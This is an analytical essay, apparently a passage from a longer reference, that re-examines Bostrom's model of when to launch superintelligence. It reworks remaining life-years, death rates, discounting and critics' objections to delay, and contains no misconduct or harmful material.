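Nigeria is a demanding test because its life expectancy is the lowest in the world. Visic's *Life Expectancy by Country, 2026* gives UN figures of 55.0 years at birth for Nigeria, 72.7 for India and 85.1 for Japan. Nigeria's figure is low mainly because about one in nine children there dies before age five, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *Why is life expectancy so low in Nigeria?*. The same newspaper's *What Is the Life Expectancy in Nigeria?* reports that Nigerians who reach 30 can expect to live to 67, and those who reach 65 to 77.

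The other half of the calculation is how old people are. *Japan vs Nigeria* gives the shares for 2025. In Nigeria, 40.5 percent of people are under 15 and 3.1 percent are 65 or over. In Japan, 11.2 percent are under 15 and 30.0 percent are 65 or over. Estimating the average years left in each age group, and weighting each group by its share of the population, gives:

Nigeria: 0.405 × 55 + 0.564 × 35 + 0.031 × 10 ≈ 42 years

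Japan: 0.112 × 78 + 0.588 × 44 + 0.300 × 13 ≈ 38.5 years

Nigerians therefore have about four more years left on average than Japanese people, even though their life expectancy at birth is 30 years lower. The group averages for Nigeria are rough, but all of them would have to be nearly four years too high to erase the difference. Indians, whose median age is about 29, have more years left than either, at roughly 45 on average.

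The same reversal appears at each country's median age. Japan's median age is 50.8, and someone that age has about 36 years left. Nigeria's is 18.3 according to Worldometer's *Nigeria Demographics*, or 19.2 according to *Japan vs Nigeria*, and someone that age has about 46 years left.

Bostrom cites Sanderson and Scherbov, whose paper covers no poor countries but shows how much population ageing can reduce the years people have left. In 2005, they forecast that the remaining life expectancy of a Japanese person of median age would fall from 41.1 years in 2000 to 35.0 in 2040, even as life expectancy at birth rose.

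Bostrom's claim is stronger when the comparison is with a younger rich country. The United States has a median age of about 39, and its residents have roughly 42 years left on average, about the same as Nigerians. But most poor countries have longer life expectancies than Nigeria, so the claim doesn't hold as a general rule. Death rates in poor countries also have more room to fall, which would widen their lead in remaining years.

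Bostrom uses the supposed link between poverty and fewer remaining years to support launching superintelligence sooner. If poor people have more years left, they would lose more of them in an early catastrophe, which would weaken this argument. His other reason, that people with a low quality of life have less to lose and more to gain, doesn't depend on how long they have left.

### Giving less weight to later years

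So far, every life-year has counted equally, whenever someone lives it. A discount rate of 3 percent a year, which Bostrom uses as his medium case, makes a year lived in 2050 count for about half as much as one lived now. His rate reflects only a pure preference for earlier benefits, not the risk of dying before later ones arrive, which the survival figures already account for.

People alive today have 372 billion life-years left, which discounting reduces to about 186 billion. Discounting also makes the date of the catastrophe much more important. Without it, ten more years starting in 2056 are worth 66 percent as much as ten more years starting now, and discounting lowers this to 27 percent.

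The loss is greatest for the young. A ten-year-old has 66.8 years left and a 70-year-old has 14.5, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. Discounting reduces these to the equivalent of about 28 and 11 years. The ratio falls to 2.5 to 1 because most of the child's years are far in the future.

Discounting future years makes postponement more valuable relative to prevention, because the years that only prevention would save come last. Postponing the catastrophe from 2036 to 2046 provides 25 percent of the value of prevention without discounting and about 40 percent with it.

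### Years in poor health

According to World Health Organization figures quoted by GeoRank, a newborn can expect to live 62.1 years in full health out of a life expectancy of 73.8, and someone aged 60 can expect 14 out of 21.7. The two sets of figures don't match exactly in date or method, but together they imply that a year after 60 counts for about 0.65 of a healthy year, and a year before 60 for about 0.9.

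People alive today will live about 154 billion of their 372 billion remaining years after turning 60. Weighting years by health reduces the total by a fifth, to about 297 billion. Ten more years starting in 2056 are then worth 61 percent as much as ten more years starting now, compared with 66 percent without the weights. Health weights change this percentage less than discounting does because they reduce the value of every decade, including years lived by young people.

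A weight of 0.65 may greatly understate how much old people value their remaining years. Bostrom describes a 1998 study, led by Joel Tsevat, in which researchers asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest of it in excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up at most a month, which implies that they valued a year in their current health at 0.92 or more of a healthy one. At a weight of 0.65, they would have given up about four months. The people who made medical decisions for these patients underestimated the patients' reluctance to give up time, and those still alive a year later were even more reluctant. If years after 60 counted for 0.92, the total would be about 340 billion instead of 297 billion.

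### Who should come first

A planner might also give more weight to some people's years than to others'. Bostrom discusses prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. His example is a choice between giving $100 to a poor person or a rich one. The poor person would usually benefit more, but a prioritarian would favor the poor person even if the rich one needed the money just as much, say for a taxi when out of cash. Similarly, someone with a short life might benefit more from an extra year and might also have a stronger claim to it.

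It isn't obvious, however, whose life counts as worse. One view is that people with the least time left are worse off, because it is bad to be close to sickness and death, and this favours the 70-year-old. If the catastrophe is postponed from 2036 to 2046, the 70-year-old gains 4.7 years, and each of those years would have to count about twice as much as one of the child's to match the child's gain. If it is postponed from 2056 to 2066, each year the 70-year-old gains would have to count about 200 times as much.

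Bostrom rejects the opposite answer, that people who have lived longest are better off because they have already had more life. In his example, a ten-year-old and a 20-year-old have the same genetic condition, which will kill each of them at 30. The only available dose of medicine would let one of them live to 50. Bostrom finds it implausible that having had less life gives the ten-year-old a stronger claim to the dose. Both will die at the same age without it, and either would gain the same 20 years from it.

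Bostrom thinks it more plausible to compare whole lifespans. The two patients then have equal claims, but the result for old and young people in general depends on future medicine. At current death rates, today's ten-year-olds would live to an average of 76.8, 40-year-olds to 78.8 and 70-year-olds to 84.5, so the ten-year-olds are worst off. If life expectancy keeps rising as it has in rich countries, he expects people now aged around 80 to have the shortest total lives, because children will benefit from decades of medical progress. In poor countries, high infant mortality makes the pattern harder to predict.

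On the last view, which Bostrom calls the "full cup", dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. It resembles the "fair innings" argument in medical ethics, which gives priority to people who would otherwise die before reaching a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would lengthen to match, but the full cup would stay at about 70.

A strict version of the full cup that counts only years before age 70 leaves about 280 billion of the 372 billion life-years. On this count, the 70-year-old gains nothing from any postponement. The 40-year-old gains 9.4 years if the catastrophe moves from 2036 to 2046, but nothing if it moves from 2056 to 2066, because they turn 70 in 2056.

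| Weighting | All remaining life-years, in billions | Ten years starting now, in billions | Ten years starting in 2056, in billions | Second decade as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 372 | 80 | 53 | 66% |
| 3% yearly discount | 186 | 69 | 19 | 27% |
| Lower weight for poor health | 297 | 69 | 42 | 61% |
| Only years before age 70 | 280 | 73 | 41 | 56% |

Bostrom replies that people who hold the full-cup view confuse old age with the illness, loneliness and loss of independence that often come with it. Few people might want many more years in those conditions, he says, but superintelligence could restore their health and youth. His point about restored youth doesn't apply when the only benefit is a later catastrophe, because the 70-year-old would spend the extra years in ordinary old age. The study of hospital patients is still evidence against the full-cup view, since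 people over 80 put a high value on those years.

Bostrom judges how well off people are by the lives they would have without AGI. But if a catastrophe in 2036 is certain unless someone postpones it, the ten-year-old will die by 20, the 40-year-old by 50 and the 70-year-old by 80. Comparing whole lifespans then strongly favours the child, as does the full cup. Giving priority to those with the least time left barely favours any of them, because all three have between 8.6 and 10 years left on average. If the catastrophe has only a 10 percent chance of happening, most of the difference between the three people still comes from how long they would live without a catastrophe.

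## When postponement also delays life-extending medicine

So far, we have assumed that anyone who escapes the catastrophe dies at an ordinary age. But a safe superintelligence might cure ageing and most diseases, and postponing it would then lead to deaths it could have prevented. Bostrom weighs those deaths against the risk of extinction in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the working paper that uses the constant death rate model. He finds that people alive today would rarely gain from a long delay.

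Bostrom thinks heart surgery is a better comparison for building superintelligence than Russian roulette, which other writers have used. A patient with advanced heart disease may die on the operating table but will die fairly soon without the operation. A more skilful surgeon might become available later, if the patient lives that long.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that after a successful launch, medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07 percent, the level of healthy 20-year-olds in rich countries, so they would live another 1,400 years on average. In a LessWrong reply, he said he had picked the number somewhat arbitrarily.

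Suppose the only choice is between launching today and never launching, and that a launch today kills everyone with probability p. Launching gives people more expected years if:

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

p < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97 percent

If life after the launch were also twice as good, the threshold would be 98.6 percent. If medicine added only 20 years, for a total of 60, with no change in quality, the threshold would be 33 percent. Using the survival table's 44.8 years instead of Bostrom's 40 lowers the original threshold only slightly, from 97.1 to 96.8 percent.

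The 97 percent figure drew much of the criticism of the paper. Bostrom replied that it would be misleading to call such a risk "acceptable". The calculation shows only that launching raises life expectancy if the risk is below that level, and his later models add other considerations.

### Waiting for a safer launch

Waiting could make a launch safer. Suppose the risk is p if the launch happens today, and research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. After t years the risk is p(t) = p × 0.9^t. In an appendix, Bostrom gives a formula for the years each person can expect if the launch happens then:

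E(t) = 40 × (1 − e^(−t/40)) + e^(−t/40) × (1 − p(t)) × 1,400

The first part is the average number of years people live before the launch. The second part is the chance of being alive at the launch, e^(−t/40), times the chance that the launch succeeds, 1 − p(t), times the 1,400 years that follow.

If the launch is certain to kill everyone whenever it happens, the second part is zero and only the postponement gain remains. For a launch in ten years, that gain is the 73 billion life-years from the earlier constant death rate model.

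To find the best launch date, Bostrom looks for the point where waiting slightly longer no longer raises E(t):

best wait = (1/r) × ln[p × (h + r) / (h − m)]

Here h is the death rate before the launch, 1/40, and m is the death rate after it, 1/1,400. The risk falls at a continuous rate r. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, r is −ln(0.9), or 0.105. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is ln(1.074)/0.105, or about 0.67 years (eight months). With a starting risk of 50 percent, it is ln(2.684)/0.105, or 9.4 years.

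In both cases people should launch when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5 percent of people would die during that year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the two effects cancel out.

Waiting eight months when the initial risk is 20 percent raises the average from 1,120 expected years to just under 1,121. Waiting 9.4 years when the initial risk is 50 percent raises it from 700 to about 910.

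In Bostrom's calculations, the best wait before launch is longest when the starting risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. The wait is shorter if research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low enough to launch, or very slow, because waiting then achieves little. With a starting risk of 5 percent, launching immediately is best even if research removes 10 percent of the risk a year.

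His later models change these waits moderately. With a starting risk of 50 percent, discounting future years at 3 percent lengthens the wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait drops to 6.7 years. It rises again to 8.4 years if each additional year of life is worth a little less than the one before, as people's reluctance to gamble with their lives suggests.

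### How many people die during a delay

All of these waits depend on how fast people die before the launch. Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5 percent a year is much too high for the early years, since his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75 percent of the world's population.

The recalculation below is this reference's own and doesn't come from Bostrom. It starts with a short delay that does nothing to make AI safer. Write L for the average number of years people have after a successful launch. During a one-year delay, nearly everyone gains a year of life before the launch. A share h of them die, and each of those people loses a chance of 1 − p of living another L years. The delay therefore gains life-years only if:

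h × (1 − p) × L < 1

If the chance of catastrophe, p, is 10 percent and people live another 1,400 years after a successful launch, a one-year delay adds about 8.3 billion life-years before the launch. But the 62 million people who die during that year lose an expected 1,260 years each, or 78 billion in total, so the net loss is about 70 billion life-years. At Bostrom's death rate, the net loss would be about 250 billion.

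People gain the extra year before the launch whether or not the launch would have killed them. Those who survive it live another 1,400 years from the launch date, whatever their age, so a later launch means they die later.

Waiting can still be worthwhile if it lowers the risk. For a short delay to break even, p has to fall each year by:

h × (1 − p) − 1/L

| | Bostrom's death rate, 2.5% a year | Actual death rate, 0.75% a year |
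|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the first year of delay | 205 million | 62 million |
| Risk above which a short delay gains life-years without improving safety, if people live 1,400 years after success | 97% | 90% |
| The same, if people live 60 years after success | 33% | 0% |
| Yearly fall in risk needed to justify waiting, if p is 10% and people live 1,400 years after success | 2.2 percentage points | 0.6 percentage points |

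If people live 1,400 years after success, using the actual death rate lowers the break-even risk from 97 to about 90 percent. That changes little for anyone who thinks extinction is unlikely. The last row matters more to them, because it covers a p of 10 percent. A year of waiting is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk to 9.4 percent, whereas Bostrom's death rate would require lowering it to 7.8 percent.

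If people lived a million years after success instead of 1,400, the reduction in risk needed at the actual death rate would rise only from 0.60 to 0.67 percentage points. The change is small because longer lives increase both the years lost with each death during the delay and the years gained from each reduction in risk.

The zero in the third row depends on the doubtful assumption that everyone has 60 years left on the launch date, even someone who is 90. Bostrom suggests that the 60-year case might be one in which medicine does not treat ageing itself, but then people older at the launch would have fewer years left. If success instead adds 20 years to whatever each person has left, the break-even risk falls from 33 to 13 percent, not to zero. For a gain as large as 1,400 years, the same change makes a difference of less than one percentage point.

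The formula also applies to the delays discussed earlier. In the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week training delay postpones superintelligence by two to three days. If a safe superintelligence would have ended all ordinary deaths, that means 340,000 to 510,000 more deaths. With p at 10 percent, the delay breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.003 to 0.005 percentage points, or between 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 20,000. The 126 days that Gould and Bostock estimated for mandatory 60-day waits would mean up to 21 million more deaths and would have to lower the risk by about 0.2 percentage points to break even.

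### Longer waits at the actual death rate

Over several years, today's death rate is too low, because the people alive now are getting older. In the survival table, their death rate averages about 0.9 percent a year over the next decade and 1.2 percent over the one after. Using these rising rates in place of Bostrom's constant one, and keeping everything else in his simplest timing model, gives the following best waits:

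| Risk if launched today | Share of the risk that research removes each year | Bostrom's best wait | Best wait with the survival table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | none | none |
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 2.3 years |
| 20% | 1% | none | none |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 20% | 50% | 2.6 years | 4.2 years |
| 50% | 1% | none | 9 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 16 years |
| 50% | 50% | 3.9 years | 5.5 years |
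| 80% | 10% | 13.8 years | 19 years |

The best wait changes most in relative terms when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year. It grows from eight months to about nine years, by which time the risk is just under 8 percent. The wait raises the average number of expected years from 1,120 to about 1,205, even though 7 percent of the people alive today die before the launch.

Bostrom's general pattern still holds. A low risk or very slow research favours launching immediately, and very fast research means a short wait. But his conclusion that most waits should last no more than a few years depends partly on a death rate that is more than three times too high.

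These waits assume that everyone gets the same 1,400 years after success. Most people who die during a delay are old, so if medicine did less for very old people, they would lose fewer years by dying before it arrived, and the best waits would be longer. One commenter on Bostrom's post asked whether only billionaires would get the treatment. Unequal access would have a similar effect. If the treatment reached one person in ten, regardless of age, and everyone else lived an ordinary lifespan, a short delay without any safety progress would gain life-years at any risk above about 50 percent, instead of 90 percent.

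Counting other dangers that a safe superintelligence might prevent would shorten the waits. Bostrom mentions nuclear war and engineered pandemics. If such disasters killed an extra 0.5 percent of people in an average year, then with p at 10 percent, the risk would have to fall by about 1.05 percentage points a year to justify waiting, instead of 0.6.

Bostrom has not revised the death rate, and his paper is still at version 1.0. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, an October 2026 paper on pacing AI, cites that version. No one in the LessWrong discussion mentions the problem, although one commenter who reproduced the model found a different error. For a risk of 95 percent that falls by 1 percent a year, Bostrom gives a wait of 14.3 years, but his own formula gives 31.4 years.

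### When to pause

In a more detailed model, Bostrom divides the time before launch into two phases. During the first, nobody can build full AGI yet, so safety researchers have to work on weaker systems. The second begins once AGI is ready to deploy and developers can choose to hold it back. Researchers can then test the actual system and use it to help with their work.

He expects safety to improve very quickly in the first weeks or months of this second phase, quickly for about another year, and then more slowly as researchers run out of easier problems. In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years and comes after AGI is ready. His strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI quickly and then slow down.

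Hurrying through the first phase is harder to justify at today's actual death rate than at the rate Bostrom uses. Suppose research removes 10 percent of the risk each year during that phase. Arriving a year sooner saves the people who would have died in that year but gives up a year of research. Without discounting, hurrying gains life-years if the risk left at launch is below 18.6 percent at Bostrom's rate, or below about 6 percent at today's. A long pause after AGI is ready might bring the risk that low, but competition might not allow one.

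Bostrom also considers tests that give evidence about whether a particular system is safe. Developers then do better to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing than to stick to a fixed date. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

He lists many ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early and seems pointless, people may be less willing to pause later, when it would do more good. It could also drive development underground or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator and ends when a competitor catches up, but he notes that any lead today is only a few months.

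### Asking again every year

A commenter on Bostrom's post suspected that his rule would never lead to a launch. Suppose the best wait today is three years. A year later, a new calculation for the people then alive might also give three years, and so might every calculation after that.

In Bostrom's basic model this doesn't happen, because the risk falls during the wait. With a starting risk of 20 percent, the best wait is 8.1 months. After four months the risk has fallen to 19.3 percent, and a new calculation gives a wait of 4.1 more months. Repeating the calculation at any point in the wait gives the same date.

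With realistic ages, repeating the calculation changes the launch date. People alive today become less willing to wait as they age and their death rate rises. The world's population, however, also gains children, who keep its death rate lower. If the rate for the whole population stayed at 0.75 percent, a planner who recalculated every year would launch after about 11 years instead of nine for a starting risk of 20 percent, and after 20 years instead of 16 for a starting risk of 50 percent.

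The commenter is right if the risk is very high and never falls. If it stays at 93 percent, launching today gives people an average of 98 years, more than twice what they would have without superintelligence. But people alive today would gain slightly more by waiting about ten years, until their death rate passes 1 percent. By then the population would include many young people who would also prefer to wait, and each new calculation could lead to another postponement.

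Bostrom describes other ways a delay could become endless. People often treat imminent harms as much worse than distant ones, so they might keep postponing the launch, like a swimmer who keeps putting off getting into cold water. The people who control the launch might also always be healthy and not very old, so waiting would keep suiting them. He thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but he worries more about it under a single dominant developer or an international body.

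### Life extension without superintelligence

Another commenter objected that Bostrom models safety progress in detail but gives no probability that medicine will extend lives without superintelligence. He doesn't estimate that probability, but he does consider how such a breakthrough would affect the timing. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, he writes, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, because most people could expect to live that long. He also calculates the best pauses if death rates before the launch fell to the level he expects after it. The pauses get longer, though not dramatically at a 3 percent discount rate.

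That probability strongly affects the choice between launching now and never launching. Suppose ordinary research would produce the same 1,400-year lives in 30 years. In the survival table, 70 percent of people alive today would live to see it, so without superintelligence people could expect about 1,006 years on average. Launching now would then be better only if the risk were below 28 percent, rather than below 97 percent.

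| Chance that medicine gives 1,400-year lives in 30 years without superintelligence | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 50% | 62% |
| 100% | 28% |

These thresholds don't account for the possibility that waiting could lower the risk further. A 10 percent chance of a breakthrough doesn't change the threshold much, so the objection depends on a breakthrough being fairly likely. Replying on LessWrong, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would favour a later launch, but said it had been slow so far. AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which he considers another reason to pause late rather than early.

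Several commenters suggested cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them. If it works, many people who die during a delay would lose nothing. Bostrom thinks there is a reasonable chance that current methods preserve people well enough, but very few people use them. Unless many more people did, cryonics would barely reduce the number of deaths that count against a delay.

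### What people care about besides their own years

Häggström objects to the whole approach in an essay written soon after the paper appeared. He is 58 and worries that an AI catastrophe will kill him before he is 65, but he also cares about future generations, whom Bostrom leaves out. Bostrom's calculations mostly measure people's wellbeing rather than what they want. Häggström doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1 percent risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, and he expects they would find the question absurd.

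He also thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by returning to the surgery comparison, saying that a patient makes the final decision but an analysis of the risks can still inform it. This explains why the calculation might be useful, but it gives people who never agreed to a launch no way to refuse it.

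Bostrom says he left out future generations so that he could study one moral view at a time. He thinks the interests of existing people deserve some weight in a fuller moral view, not that they are all that matters. He also argues that governments already pay far more attention to current citizens than to people who might live in the distant future. One critic replied that governments also plan for nuclear waste and climate change, and that almost any politician would regard human extinction as a disaster even if everyone alive lived out their lives happily.

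Even a limited concern for the future can lengthen the wait. The commenter who reproduced Bostrom's model assumed people would give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy to make a future for humanity more likely. With a risk of 20 percent that falls by 10 percent a year, the wait grew from eight months to 11 years. With the survival table, the same sacrifice allows a wait of about 24 years, by which time the risk would be below 2 percent.

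The same commenter questioned a footnote in which Bostrom says that p can also stand for the share of people who die at the launch. Under that reading, the 97 percent threshold also applies to a launch that is certain to kill 97 percent of people but gives everyone else 1,400 years of life. Most people would find such a launch horrifying, but it might be better for humanity's future than a 97 percent chance that nobody survives. Bostrom replied that deliberately killing people may differ morally from letting technology develop, even if the expected results are the same. Many people would also object to such unequal outcomes. His later models allow for some reluctance to gamble, but not for either of these concerns.

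Some critics think some outcomes are worse than death. For example, a superintelligence that served only a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's p doesn't include this risk because it is the probability of extinction, and a thousand years of servitude would count as a gain in life-years.

### Whether delay harms people alive today

In the LessWrong discussion, Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, defended Bostrom's focus on existing people. He argued that a pause would gravely harm billions of people by delaying medical progress. He said that if more than 10^23 possible future people count equally, the interests of everyone alive today become negligible, and he rejects any moral view with that result.

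Another commenter called the delayed cures a "forgone benefit" rather than a harm, arguing that a scientist who retires a year before discovering a cure hasn't harmed the patients who die without it. Barnett answered that a government ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation. The number of life-years lost is the same either way, though the distinction may affect who deserves blame.

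Barnett acknowledges that his case depends largely on the risk being low. Assuming the actual death rate and 1,400 years of life after success, completely removing a 1 percent risk would justify a delay of at most about 18 months, and completely removing a 10 percent risk would justify up to about 13 years. With Bostrom's death rate, the 13-year limit would fall to little more than four years.

A well-timed pause might remove much of the risk far more quickly. Suppose AGI is ready, launching it today has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and a year of testing would cut that to 5 percent. About 62 million people would die during the year, and a successful launch could have saved most of them. Even so, people alive today would gain about 500 billion expected life-years from the pause, or roughly 60 years each. If the year of testing lowered the risk only from 10 to 9.5 percent, they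 would lose about 12 billion expected life-years.
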